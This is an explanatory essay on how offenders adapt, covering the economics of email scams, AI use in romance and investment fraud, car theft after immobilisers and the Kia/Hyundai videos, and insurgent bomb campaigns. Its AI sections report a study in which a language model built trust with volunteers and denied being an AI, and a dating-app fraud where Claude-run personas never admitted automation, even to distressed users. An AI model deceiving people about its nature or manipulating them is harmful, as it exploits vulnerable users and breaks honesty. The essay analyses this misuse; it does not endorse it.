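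Herley argues that naming Nigeria helps the fraudster, even though many people have heard of this fraud, because an absurd story discourages nearly everyone except the people most likely to pay. Sending another email takes almost no effort, but the correspondence that follows takes time. Someone who writes back for three weeks and then becomes suspicious is therefore worse for the fraudster than someone who deletes the first message.

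In the model, a fraudster can reach N people, and a fraction d of them are "viable", meaning that they would pay. Corresponding with a viable person brings a net gain G, and corresponding with anyone else costs C. The fraudster ends up corresponding with a fraction tp of the viable people (true positives) and a fraction fp of the others (false positives). The expected profit is

N·[d·tp·G − (1−d)·fp·C]

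Corresponding with everybody is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G+C). Otherwise the fraudster has to be selective, and any message that attracts more viable people will also attract more of the others. Profit is highest where

dtp/dfp = [(1−d)/d]·(C/G)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the fraudster gains viable people as the number of non-viable people increases. At the most profitable point, the extra income from viable people equals the loss from time wasted on the others. The rarer viable people are, the larger the right-hand side becomes, and the choosier the fraudster has to be.

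Suppose that a fraudster emails a million people, of whom one in 10,000 is viable. A victim is worth $2,000 and a fruitless correspondence costs $20. (These numbers are invented, as are the replies below.)

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people who reply | 60 | 30 |
| Other people who reply | 9,999 | 500 |
| Income from victims | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of the other replies | $199,980 | $10,000 |
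| Result | Loss of $79,980 | Profit of $50,000 |

The absurd email loses half the victims but gets rid of 95 per cent of the people who would waste the fraudster's time.

Herley shows how quickly fraudsters do worse as viable victims become rarer. In one example, a successful attack earns nine times what a failed one costs, and the attacker correctly judges whether a person is viable 90 per cent of the time. If one person in ten is viable, the best strategy reaches 82 per cent of viable people. If one in a hundred is viable, it reaches only 34 per cent, so the number of victims falls about 24-fold. Herley therefore suggests wasting fraudsters' time by having people reply who don't intend to pay.

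Herley had no data on how many people pay after receiving each kind of email. The count of emails that mention Nigeria fits a simpler explanation equally well: fraudsters copy each other's emails. The two explanations could both be true. Herley expects attackers to find a good strategy mostly by trial and error, and if the absurd version earned more, fraudsters could have copied it without anybody understanding why it worked.

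The compounds send believable first messages and filter people in the early conversation instead, when workers have to find out a person's job, family background, daily schedule and experience of investing. The team then decides whether to continue, based on whether the person has money and shows signs that they may be easy to manipulate, such as loneliness. Workers talk to many people who will never pay, but forced labour is cheap. The model predicts that fraudsters will be less choosy about whom they talk to when the cost of pursuing each person (C) is low.

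### Choosing targets instead of adapting to them

A target's viability depends partly on the fraudster, because some people would pay one who answered their questions well but not one limited to a script. Herley leaves this out by treating viability as fixed for a given attack.

Suppose that 100 of the 9,999 other people who answered the plausible email are like this. A fraudster who could improvise, at the same cost per conversation, would find 160 victims and make about $122,000. But if skilled fraudsters cost twice as much, adding $20 to the cost of each conversation, the plausible email would lose about $79,000, and using a script and an absurd email would be more profitable.

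So a fraudster who only wants to make a profit, and has a large population to choose from, can choose targets instead of adapting to them. But adapting could do more harm. In the profitable version of the example, the fraudster who could improvise had more than five times as many victims as the one with the absurd email. Filtering also doesn't help a fraudster who wants one particular person's savings.

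The compounds use cheap labour to screen targets and build trust, then a few skilled people where a mistake would be expensive. This is evidence that their managers consider skill valuable at the stage where victims hand over money. It doesn't show how much the fraud would earn without that skill, because nobody has published a comparison with a compound where ordinary workers handled that stage too.

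An AI system could change this calculation by making conversations cheaper, even if it handled the unexpected no better than a script. If a fruitless conversation cost $1 instead of $20, the script-bound fraudster in the example would make about $110,000 with the plausible email and $59,500 with the absurd one. The fraudster would switch to the plausible email and find 60 victims instead of 30. The time-wasters that Herley recommends would also cost the fraudster much less.

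### Testing language models as confidence tricksters

Scam companies already use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about AI in late 2024, and all 34 they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They mostly used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies from the chat history. None described a company that had automated the whole trust-building stage. The main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models.

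The researchers ran a week-long experiment to test whether a model could build trust by itself. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged text messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day, without knowing that one was an AI system. The AI partner ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for summaries and other background tasks. The human partners came from the university and had six hours of training. Both kinds of partner followed a seven-day plan based on real scam playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic. Of the 32 volunteers who started, 22 finished.

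The volunteers trusted the AI partner more overall (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). The AI also scored higher on reliability and a scale of online trust, but these differences were not statistically significant. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent and the humans 18 per cent.

That second result is weaker than it looks, because the percentages correspond to only about ten people who complied with the AI and four who complied with the human. On a standard paired test, such a difference would be statistically significant only if all four also complied with the AI. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the humans recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app.

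Gressel and colleagues think their human partners were weaker than real scammers, who have months of practice and work under threat. But real scammers often juggle dozens of conversations, so they may be less attentive, and attentiveness seems to have been one of the AI's main strengths. The experiment did not test first contact, because the volunteers had already agreed to talk. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

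The AI forgot one person's name and introduced itself to somebody a second time, but the volunteers accepted its excuses about being forgetful. When some of them suspected that they were talking to an AI, it denied this, and nearly all of them believed it. The denial was scripted, since the researchers had told the model in advance not to reveal what it was. The excuses were closer to improvisation, but they were easy to make because the listener was friendly and nothing was at stake.

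After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight. It could also mean that the signs were fairly clear but the volunteers had no reason to look for them. A real victim might look harder when asked for $50,000. But developers have released much more capable models since this experiment, so it is a poor guide to the limits of current AI.

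Official statistics cannot yet show how much fraud depends on AI. The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. According to Security Point Break, investment fraud accounted for $632 million of those losses and romance fraud for just over $19 million. Victims who did not suspect AI would not have mentioned it, and others may have blamed it wrongly.

### A dating network with 4,700 AI personas

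By 2026, at least one operation had left most of its conversations to AI. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a fraud in which a Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Anthropic found that more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the personas, an average of at most about 94 per person.

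The personas' script was a set of standing instructions to move through a fixed series of conversational stages, never admit to being automated, and deflect requests for photos or video calls. The studio's software tracked which users had become suspicious. In nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled, Claude stayed in character, even when a user disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

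The studio also recruited real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, and mixed their profiles in with the others. It needed them to make live video calls and follow users back on social media, which the AI could not do. Requests for video calls are predictable on a dating app, and the studio had hired people to handle them before any came. The recruits barely had to improvise in their written messages either, because another AI model suggested three replies and they tapped one.

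The studio had also removed the need for the skilled persuasion that the compounds reserve for their best people. Users bought coins in the app each time they wanted to send more messages, so nobody had to talk them into one large payment or explain why they could not have their money back. This probably also reduced the loss per victim, though Anthropic does not say how much the users spent.

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so the 2026 network doesn't show how common such operations are. In a more limited case from 2025, a bot on the messaging service Telegram wrote dating-app messages for scammers, who still ran the frauds themselves. Anthropic found a much larger scale in the 2026 network, but no new technique for misusing AI.

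## Car theft after immobilisers and after the Kia and Hyundai videos

Car theft is a good test of what offenders do when a familiar method stops working. An immobiliser prevents a car's engine from starting unless a chip in the key sends the right code. Manufacturers began to fit immobilisers in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and thieves could no longer hot-wire the newest cars. They could give up, look for older cars, find another method or turn to another crime.

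In the 2020s, online videos taught people in the United States to steal Kias and Hyundais that lacked immobilisers. The two companies then blocked the method with a software update, and thieves faced a similar choice.

### The Dutch immobiliser rule

The European Union required immobilisers in all new cars from October 1998. Most manufacturers started early, and the share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent in 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) treated this as a natural experiment, because whether a car had the device depended mostly on when it was built rather than on how worried its owner was or how much thieves wanted it.

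Van Ours and Vollaard had records of every car stolen in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008, and worked out theft rates for 24 common models by age and calendar year. Each year, thieves took on average 3.9 of every 1,000 cars without a standard immobiliser and 1.9 of every 1,000 with one. But the cars with immobilisers were also newer, so the researchers adjusted for the car's model, age and year of manufacture, and for anything that affected all cars in a given year.

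They report that the immobiliser reduced a car's risk of theft by 72 per cent, which is too high. Their model uses the logarithm of the theft rate, so a coefficient of −0.72 means a fall of 1 − e^(−0.72), or about 51 per cent. This is close to the difference between the simple averages.

Some thieves seem to have moved to older cars. Once a model had a standard immobiliser, thefts of its older, unprotected versions rose by about 30 per cent (a coefficient of 0.26), but this estimate is imprecise and the true rise could be close to zero. Thefts of protected cars fell by about 37 per cent compared with unprotected cars before the change. The working paper puts this net effect at 46 per cent, and the published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts it at 40 per cent. The published version also estimates that manufacturers had to fit immobilisers to 34 cars, at €50 each, to prevent one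 theft.

The net figure does not show how far thefts fell nationwide. If half of all cars had the device and all cars had started with the same risk, a 37 per cent fall for one half and a 30 per cent rise for the other would reduce the total by less than 4 per cent. Yet *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) reports that Dutch vehicle theft fell by 85 per cent between 1995 and 2008. Either thieves moved to older cars much less than the estimate suggests, or they did so only for a while, or something else was also reducing theft.

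Farrell favours the second explanation. He points out that van Ours and Vollaard measured displacement when there were still plenty of unprotected cars to steal. He also thinks they underestimated the effect of immobilisers, because they left out sports and luxury cars, which thieves often targeted and which got the devices early.

### General Motors and the American decline

Farrell's own evidence comes from the United States, where General Motors began fitting immobilisers to its most frequently stolen models in 1986. He compared these models with similar American cars without immobilisers.

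| Thefts of new cars per 1,000 built | 1983–88 | 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors models that got immobilisers | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| Similar models without them | 4.5 | 4.3 |

The theft rate fell by 78 per cent in one group and hardly changed in the other, which is strong evidence that immobilisers worked. The company started with models that had unusually high theft rates, so some of the fall could have happened anyway, but that would not explain why their rate ended up at half that of the other group.

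Farrell goes further, concluding that immobilisers caused the entire 80 per cent decline in American vehicle theft between 1990 and 2020. That is harder to accept because, according to van Ours and Vollaard, only about a third of American cars had an immobiliser 20 years after the device came on the market. Farrell replies that manufacturers protected the riskiest models first, so a small share of cars could account for a large share of thefts. But he also shows that thefts of Chryslers and Hondas rose as General Motors and Ford made their cars more secure, and he thinks some thieves had moved to these easier targets. By 1994, Chrysler made five of the ten models with the highest theft rates.

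### Joyriders and professionals

Joyriders steal a car to drive it for an evening, while professional thieves steal one to sell, whole or in parts. Van Ours and Vollaard had no information about who stole each car, so they compared the effect of immobilisers across types of car, relying on police investigators' impression that joyriders mostly take cheap cars from the street. The percentages below are calculated from their coefficients as before.

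| Type of car | Example | Estimated fall in thefts |
|---|---|---|
| City car | Renault Twingo | 49% |
| Economy | Opel Corsa | 53% |
| Compact | Volkswagen Golf | 29% |
| Mid-size | Volkswagen Passat | 27% |
| Executive | BMW 5-series | 15% |

The fall in thefts of executive cars is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Immobilisers would produce this pattern if they stopped joyriders more often than professionals. It could also arise because some owners of expensive cars already had immobilisers, so the rule requiring them made less difference.

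Studies that track whether stolen cars were recovered are better evidence. Joyriders usually abandon the car, while professional thieves keep it from being found. Farrell cites a review in which 15 of 16 studies found that immobilisers had reduced theft, and most of those found a larger fall in thefts where the car was later recovered. In Britain, theft for joyriding and transport almost vanished, but theft for resale did not.

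Attempted thefts in Britain also began to fall later than completed ones. Farrell takes this to mean that some thieves kept trying for a while before giving up. Most do not seem to have found another way to steal cars. Van Ours and Vollaard mention anecdotal evidence that only a minority of Dutch thieves changed their method, for instance by breaking into homes to get the keys. There is also no sign that they moved to motorcycles, since theft of those was falling too.

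Few of these responses required thieves to improvise. They already knew how to steal an older car or take the key first, so doing either meant only adjusting a step in their routine. The professionals who carried on may have been more skilled than the joyriders, but they also had more to lose by stopping, and it isn't possible to tell from the theft figures how much each of these mattered.

### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

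American law does not require immobilisers. They were standard on 26 per cent of Hyundai's and Kia's 2015 models, but on 96 per cent of other manufacturers', according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025). The institute, a non-profit that analyses insurance claims, has followed the thefts since they began to rise.

Until 2020, thieves stole Hyundais and Kias about as often as other cars. During the Covid-19 pandemic, social media users began posting videos showing how to steal them (IIHS, *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*, 2024), including on TikTok (ABC News, *Software upgrades for Hyundai, Kia help cut theft rates*).

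Thefts of Hyundais and Kias rose by more than 1,000 per cent between early 2020 and the first half of 2023, according to KTVZ's *After a rash of stolen cars, Hyundai and Kia’s new anti-theft software*. Automotive Dive reports that in the second half of 2023 they were eight times as high as thefts of other brands. In some months, the cars most at risk had an annualised rate of more than 37 theft claims per 1,000 insured cars, while the average for all manufacturers stayed below three throughout. These claims are for lost property, so they leave out anyone hurt or killed when a thief crashed a stolen car.

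The affected models went back to 2011, so many of these cars had been on the road with the same weakness for years without attracting unusual attention. Someone had to find the method, but thefts increased this much only after other people could copy it from a video. The pandemic may have contributed by leaving young people with little to do, but if it had been the main cause, thefts of other makes should also have risen sharply.

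### What the software update changed

From February 2023, Hyundai and Kia offered a free software update that should let a car start only with a key in the ignition. Updated cars also get a window sticker that warns thieves. The Highway Loss Data Institute compared claims for updated cars with claims for eligible cars not yet updated, adjusting for model, location, the driver's age and other differences.

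Updated cars had 46 per cent fewer theft claims of all kinds, including theft of parts and belongings, and 52 per cent fewer thefts of the whole car. They also had 50 per cent more vandalism claims. The institute suggests that would-be thieves damaged cars in failed attempts to steal them. If so, many of them did not notice the sticker or any other deterrent, followed the steps in the video and gave up when the car would not start. The claims do not show whether they then tried another car.

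Thieves still took updated cars about half as often as cars without the update. *How effective is the Hyundai, Kia anti-theft software?* (Shulz, 2024) quotes a critic who suggests that many thieves may have found a way round the update, or that other security systems installed by owners may have interfered with it. A simpler explanation is that some of the stolen cars may have had no working protection, because the update protects a car only if the driver locks it with the key fob. In other cases, a thief may have used a different method that was already well known.

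Owners also chose whether to get the update. Careful owners may have been quicker to get it and may also park in safer places, which would make the update look more effective than it was. The Dutch comparison mostly avoids this problem because the law determined which cars had the device.

By December 2024, theft claims for the eligible cars had fallen by about 70 per cent from their peak in mid-2023. The update can explain only part of this fall. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute, about 40 per cent of eligible cars had received it by then. If thefts of those cars fell by 46 per cent and nothing else changed, total thefts would fall by about 18 per cent. Automotive Dive gives a higher take-up of about 60 per cent, but even then total thefts would fall by only 28 per cent.

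Thefts of cars without the update also fell. If thieves had moved from updated cars to the others, thefts of the others should have risen, unless fading interest in stealing these makes outweighed the shift. The institute thinks awareness of the update may have protected cars that did not have it. The craze, which spread through social media, could also have passed on its own. Either way, there is little sign that many people who had learned one method from a video went on to learn another.

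### How thieves caught up

Before immobilisers, better ignition locks also reduced car theft for a while. American manufacturers had fitted them by 1969, and Farrell reports that thefts fell by about a third between 1970 and the early 1980s. Then thieves learned to break the locks. A 1986 study he quotes estimated that one well-known technique might account for as many as 80 per cent of vehicle thefts. A few thieves must have worked out the technique, and most of the rest copied them.

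General Motors replaced its first immobiliser design after people found weaknesses in it, and a later version that was meant to be tamper-proof turned out not to be. British manufacturers went through six generations of immobilisers between 1993 and 2014.

Van Ours and Vollaard report that Dutch thieves took about ten years to find an electronic way round European immobilisers. Thieves had to reprogram the car, which takes preparation and technical knowledge, so the method was of little use to an occasional joyrider. Farrell says thieves' more recent methods include using devices to bypass immobilisers and attacking cars' onboard computers.

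Keyless cars, which unlock and start while the key stays in the owner's pocket, have given thieves another electronic system to attack. Building the first device that defeats such a system takes invention, but a thief who buys a copy can use it without understanding how it works. The thief may still need skill to choose a car and sell it. This division of labour resembles the market for software exploits, where a few vendors supplied mass attackers.

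Electronic theft has not undone the earlier decline. The official statistics for England and Wales that Farrell cites show that car theft in 2023 was 86.4 per cent below its 1992 peak. But this total counts thefts rather than losses, so it would not reflect any increase in losses caused by thieves moving from old cars to expensive new ones. It also does not show how many of the remaining thefts were electronic.

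The ten-year delay has two possible explanations. Immobilisers may have been very hard to defeat, or thieves may have had little reason to try while they could still find cars without them. The second explanation matches the behaviour of mass attackers on the internet, who keep using an old exploit until a new one is worth the effort. It could also apply to joyriders, who had older cars to steal for many years. It fits professionals less well. Those who wanted nearly new cars ran out of unprotected ones within a few years, so they had a reason to find a new method early, and it still took them about a decade.

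### How often crime moves elsewhere

Critics of situational crime prevention have often argued that it displaces crime to other targets, methods or kinds of offence without reducing it. If that always happened, immobilisers would not have reduced crime overall.

In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures. The evaluations contained 574 checks for displacement or its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among targets the measure does not cover. They found signs of displacement in 26 per cent of the checks and of diffusion in 27 per cent. The fall in thefts of Kias and Hyundais without the update may be an example of diffusion. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to compare the sizes of these effects, displacement tended to be smaller than the original reduction in crime.

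These percentages are shares of checks, and one evaluation could contain several checks, so they do not mean that a quarter of blocked offenders carried on elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers looked for evidence merely "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and it recommends using the numbers only as a general guide.

A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covered 43 studies of measures applied across medium-sized or large areas. The size of the area matters because crime may move further than the next street, where most evaluations measure displacement. This review did not find displacement to be common either.

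The evidence is weakest on whether offenders changed their method, the form of displacement from which we could learn most about improvisation. Only 49 of the 574 checks in the 2009 review looked at this, and Guerette and Bowers thought the evaluations were generally too poorly designed to give a reliable answer. Most of the research is about whether offenders went somewhere else.

Evaluations are also usually short. If researchers had studied Dutch immobilisers for only two or three years, they would have seen thieves switch to older cars and found no sign that thieves could defeat the device. They would have missed the new method, which took about ten years to appear.

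### Resourceful offenders

Ekblom and Tilley (2000), in *Going equipped. Criminology, situational crime prevention and the resourceful offender*, argue that offenders can exploit an opportunity only if they have the resources. Researchers therefore need to ask what resources a crime requires, who has them, and how they develop and spread. The Kia and Hyundai case fits this argument well, because the opportunity had existed for years but most potential thieves did not know how to exploit it until somebody posted a video. A device that reprograms a car also makes thefts possible for people who could not have built it.

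The low rates of displacement in evaluations may therefore not last. An offender who gives up this year because of a new lock might start again as soon as somebody sells a tool that opens it. Ekblom (1999) argues in *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles?* that over decades the more enterprising offenders find new methods, defenders respond, and measures that fail to keep up become obsolete. He accepts that most criminals are not especially talented or innovative, and that over a short period crime may just shift a little from one target to another.

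Ekblom's main example is the safe. From the mid-19th century, manufacturers and safe-crackers took turns gaining the advantage. New cutting tools made old safes vulnerable, manufacturers changed the materials, and thieves turned to attacking the locks. Better alarms and materials eventually made the work so demanding that thieves without expensive equipment and specialist knowledge had to give it up. Ekblom describes safe-crackers as virtually extinct. His own example shows that offenders do not always catch up, even over a century.

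Ekblom also expected new security measures to work for shorter and shorter periods as technological change accelerated. The car theft evidence neither confirms nor refutes this. American ignition locks and European immobilisers each gave car owners roughly a decade of protection, although some early immobilisers failed sooner. The Kia and Hyundai update had been available for less than two years when the Highway Loss Data Institute's figures ended, and thefts of those cars were still falling.

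## Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan

Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan often hid homemade bombs, known as improvised explosive devices (IEDs), beside roads. The American-led coalitions in both countries changed their vehicles, equipment and tactics during the fighting, much faster than carmakers redesigned their locks. The two wars are therefore a good test of whether routine methods stop working against opponents who keep responding.

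Roadside bombs accounted for more than 80 per cent of fatal attacks on coalition forces, according to Live Science's *Deadly Dance Between Taliban and U.S. Forces Mirrors Predator and Prey Evolution*. This is a share of attacks, not deaths, and it combines two wars in which the use of bombs changed greatly over time. In 2009 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that insurgents' use of bombs had begun to decline in Iraq, while incidents in Afghanistan had risen significantly.

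### What the countermeasures cost

In 2006 the US Defense Department put the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) in charge of its response to roadside bombs. By the end of fiscal year 2009, Congress had given JIEDDO more than $16 billion, GAO reported, and other parts of the department had spent at least $1.5 billion. The department also spent $22.7 billion on MRAPs, armoured vehicles built to survive mines and ambushes. Erwin, in *Wasteful spending in the war against roadside bombs*, puts JIEDDO's funding from 2006 through 2011 at more than $18 billion. That is not much more than the 2009 total, so either its funding fell sharply after 2009 or the two figures count different things.

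It is hard to say what the money achieved. The GAO found that JIEDDO had no reliable way to measure its overall effectiveness, Inside Defense reported. Erwin counts 1,340 separate programmes against these bombs across the department and the armed services, and the Center for Public Integrity quotes auditors who found that the department had no comprehensive database of them. In 2016 the department's inspector general found that the agency, by then renamed, had not determined whether more than $100 million of its equipment worked, according to Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016). One problem was that the Army had disbanded the team that collected reports from the field.

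The spending therefore shows how seriously the United States took the bombs, but not how much the insurgents had to change in response.

### Armour, troops and networks

The armoured vehicles, known as MRAPs, gave insurgents a different kind of target. In *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) point out that MRAPs are slow and can use only certain routes. When the coalition moved them to Afghanistan, its forces there began to operate much as they had in Iraq. This similarity would have made it easier for insurgents in one place to copy tactics that had succeeded in another, as Johnson and colleagues think they did.

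Some fighters also travelled between the two countries and could have passed on methods in person. Johnson and colleagues cite a Wikipedia article and two newspaper reports for this. These are evidence that people moved, but not that they brought any particular tactic with them. Afghan groups may have worked out their own responses.

In Iraq the United States also sent more troops, in what became known as the surge. Around that time, the gaps between days on which insurgents killed coalition soldiers stopped shrinking and began to lengthen. They were still generally lengthening when the data ended in summer 2010, so the insurgents had not found a way to regain their earlier pace. The extra troops may not be the only cause, because other things changed during the same years, including the loyalties of some armed groups.

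Inside Defense reports that JIEDDO later moved $350 million from defeating the bombs to attacking "the network", its term for the people who made the bombs, supplied the parts and put the bombs in place. This makes most sense if a few skilled people supply many others, since capturing one bomb maker might then prevent dozens of attacks.

None of these examples shows how long insurgents took to respond. Johnson and colleagues used records that give the date, province and general cause of each death. No one can tell from such records whether an attack was the first use of a new tactic or a repeat of an old one.

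### The progress curve

With some funding from JIEDDO, Johnson and colleagues studied how insurgents in Afghanistan had managed to kill soldiers more and more often while fighting a much stronger army. They used a method from manufacturing research called a progress curve, which describes how quickly people improve at a task as they repeat it. Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* explains that groups usually get faster at difficult tasks with repetition, whether they are building aircraft or performing surgery.

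The researchers looked at each province separately and counted "fatal days", on which hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier. Their formula for the gap before the nth fatal day is

τₙ = τ₁·n^(−b)

Here τ₁ is the gap between the first two fatal days, numbered 0 and 1. The exponent b determines how fast the gaps shrink. If τ₁ is 100 days and b is 0.5, the fourth gap is 50 days, the 25th is 20 days and the 100th is 10 days. If b is zero, the gaps stay the same, and if it is negative, they get longer, as they did in Iraq after the surge.

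Provinces with a long first gap tended to have a high b. For Afghan provinces, the best-fitting line was

b = 0.91·log₁₀(τ₁) − 1.25

and it explained about 90 per cent of the variation in b (R² = 0.9). With this line, one can predict a province's whole future from its first gap. The table works this out for three imaginary provinces.

| First gap | b | 10th gap | 50th gap | 100th gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
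| 30 days | 0.09 | 24 days | 21 days | 19 days |
| 100 days | 0.57 | 27 days | 11 days | 7 days |
| 300 days | 1.00 | 30 days | 6 days | 3 days |

Johnson and colleagues found that such predictions agreed surprisingly well with what happened in Kandahar, Kabul and Farah over several years. In other provinces, even the worst prediction had the right order of magnitude. As the war went on, the actual dates tended to fall later than predicted. The researchers took this as a sign that the military was getting better at disrupting attacks.

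About half the provinces had too few fatal days to fit a curve, so they are missing from the results. The provinces also fall less closely along a line when the analysis covers only bomb deaths and includes Iraq before the surge.

### A weakness in the fit

The three imaginary provinces start with very different gaps between fatal days, but their tenth gaps are almost the same. This is because τ₁ cancels out of the two formulas when log₁₀(n) equals 1/0.91, which happens between the 12th and 13th fatal days. At that point, every province has a gap of about 24 days.

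The pattern could arise without any connection between the provinces. Johnson and colleagues took both b and τ₁ from the same fitted line for each province. A line fitted through scattered points passes through the middle of them, so if it slopes down more steeply, it must also start higher. Among provinces with similar gaps in the middle of their records, those with a higher b would therefore tend to have a higher τ₁.

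Johnson and colleagues say that the points would be scattered at random if the provinces were independent. But the two numbers that make up each point are estimated from the same line, so the points wouldn't be scattered at random even then. It is unclear how much of the R² of 0.9 comes from this effect. Researchers could find out by simulating independent provinces and measuring how closely their points fit a line.

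This problem affects the supposed link between provinces more than the finding that gaps shrank within them. The question there is why they shrank.

### Whether the insurgents were learning

Johnson and colleagues explain the curve as an arms race. They call the insurgents the "Red Queen", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place, and the military the "Blue King". Fatal days occur more often as the insurgents' lead grows. If the military never adapts, the lead grows steadily and b is 1. If it matches every advance, both the lead and b stay near zero.

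Between these extremes, the researchers model the race as a series of coin tosses. Heads increases the insurgents' lead by one and tails reduces it by one. After n tosses, the typical distance from the starting point is proportional to the square root of n, which gives a b of 0.5. The values of b for real provinces are spread around 0.5. In this model, the military would be ahead in about half the races, which might explain why half the provinces were quiet.

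Johnson and colleagues note that the mathematics is the same whether insurgents got ahead by good luck or clever tactics, so the curve is compatible with learning but isn't evidence of it. The Monkey Cage (2011), a political science blog, nonetheless summarised the theory as an arms race with constant innovation on both sides.

The researchers also left out attacks that killed nobody, because these happened almost every day. Without them, we can't calculate the share of attacks that succeeded, the number most likely to show whether insurgents were learning. Suppose insurgents in one province make 100 attacks in a year, and five of them, on separate days, kill somebody. If they kill on ten days the next year, they may have doubled their success rate or made 200 attacks.

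*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) found a similar curve for 910 terrorist groups worldwide between 1968 and 2008, and explained it by recruitment. The median time to the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its 12th and 21 days after its 25th. In the paper's model, attacks attract recruits, who form new cells that plan attacks in parallel. A group with six cells that each need 120 days per attack will attack every 20 days on average, though no cell has become faster.

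In a later version of their paper, Clauset and Gleditsch object that Johnson and colleagues' theory is hard to test because nobody has specified how real events move either side ahead in the abstract race. Group size is easier to test because researchers can count members. They found that larger groups did have shorter gaps between attacks, but that attacks did not become deadlier with experience. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 attacks killed 5.1.

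This seriously weakens the learning explanation but does not rule it out, because a group facing better defences might need more skill just to kill the same number of people. The evidence on group size is also rough. It consists of experts' estimates of each group's maximum size, in broad bands such as 100 to 1,000 members, and the main comparison covers 80 groups. With one estimate per group, Clauset and Gleditsch could not tell whether a group's attacks became more frequent as it grew. Only 23 per cent of groups made more than ten attacks, and those groups may have attacked more often from the start, which would lower the median gap between attacks even if no group had sped up.

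Recruitment still seems the better explanation for much of the pattern, because it requires fewer assumptions and some direct evidence supports it. If so, insurgents did more harm mainly because more people used the same methods. Clauset and Gleditsch think people must plan each attack around a particular target, which limits how far attacks can be automated. They expected that "without advances in general artificial intelligence", this would hold even for cyberterrorism.

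### What a manual leaves out

If more people could do more harm by repeating a method, how they learn it matters. The political scientist Michael Kenney has argued that written instructions are not enough to learn from.

Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, distinguishes *techne*, technical knowledge that people can write down, from *mētis*, practical skill that they gain only by doing. He thinks the internet spreads *techne* well and *mētis* poorly.

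Kenney interviewed militants, police officers and intelligence analysts during five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain. In *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010), he writes that the doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 were well educated but lacked the bomb-making skills of the petty criminals who attacked London's transport system in 2005. Fifty-six people died in the 2005 attack.

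His other main example concerns local knowledge. Al-Qaeda originally chose Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar as pilots for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, but they needed help even to rent a flat in California, and they struggled with English and flight training. The men who replaced them as pilots had lived in Germany for years. Several of the 2004 Madrid train bombers drew on contacts and experience from drug trafficking.

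Practice is also risky because neighbours or the police may notice people rehearsing an attack. Some trainers therefore let students practise only on the last day, which protects the group but leaves the students less skilled.

Kenney's cases are the strongest objection to the idea that a copied manual is enough to do great harm. Cisco Talos thought amateurs could use Conti's ransomware manual to attack large companies, but nobody tested this, and Kenney's cases are a reason to doubt such judgements.

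The Heritage Foundation's *Why Britain Is the Perfect Terror Target* counted 142 Islamist plots in Europe between January 2014 and May 2017. About 40 involved explosives, and apparently only six of those injured or killed anyone. Police stopped some plots before the attackers' skill mattered, so these figures don't measure how often bomb makers failed. A lack of bomb-making skill doesn't always prevent an attack, either. In 2017 a group in Spain accidentally blew up its own bomb-making site, then killed people with vehicles instead.

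Researchers disagree about how much online instructions help bomb-makers. Conway, Parker and Looney report that many academics see a role for online magazines, while sceptics reply that bomb-making requires hands-on training and that many published instructions are wrong. Some Islamic State operatives later coached sympathisers over the internet, so novices could ask them questions. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a 2026 article, finds limited evidence that AI has made terrorists significantly more capable.

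### Practised skill and improvisation

Kenney's evidence counts against relying on written instructions, but less clearly against relying on routine. A bomb maker who has made the same device many times has practical skill but is still copying when making another. Similarly, practice had made the searches of the experienced burglars in Nee's research more automatic. The local knowledge that helped the 11 September pilots is closer to improvisation, because it lets people deal with situations that no instructor foresaw.

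The successful attackers were not especially skilled either. According to the National Institute of Justice's *How Terrorists Learn*, Kenney found basic mistakes and "sheer sloppiness" in both the Madrid and London attacks. The attackers needed some practical skill, but far less than complete mastery.

The Madrid bombers' mistakes mattered more after their attack. *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008) describes how sloppy work helped investigators find them quickly, which prevented more attacks and stopped them from teaching others. An insurgency can keep its experienced people for longer. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan could also practise during the war itself, so the report's findings about small groups in European cities may be a poor guide to how hard it was for insurgents to learn.

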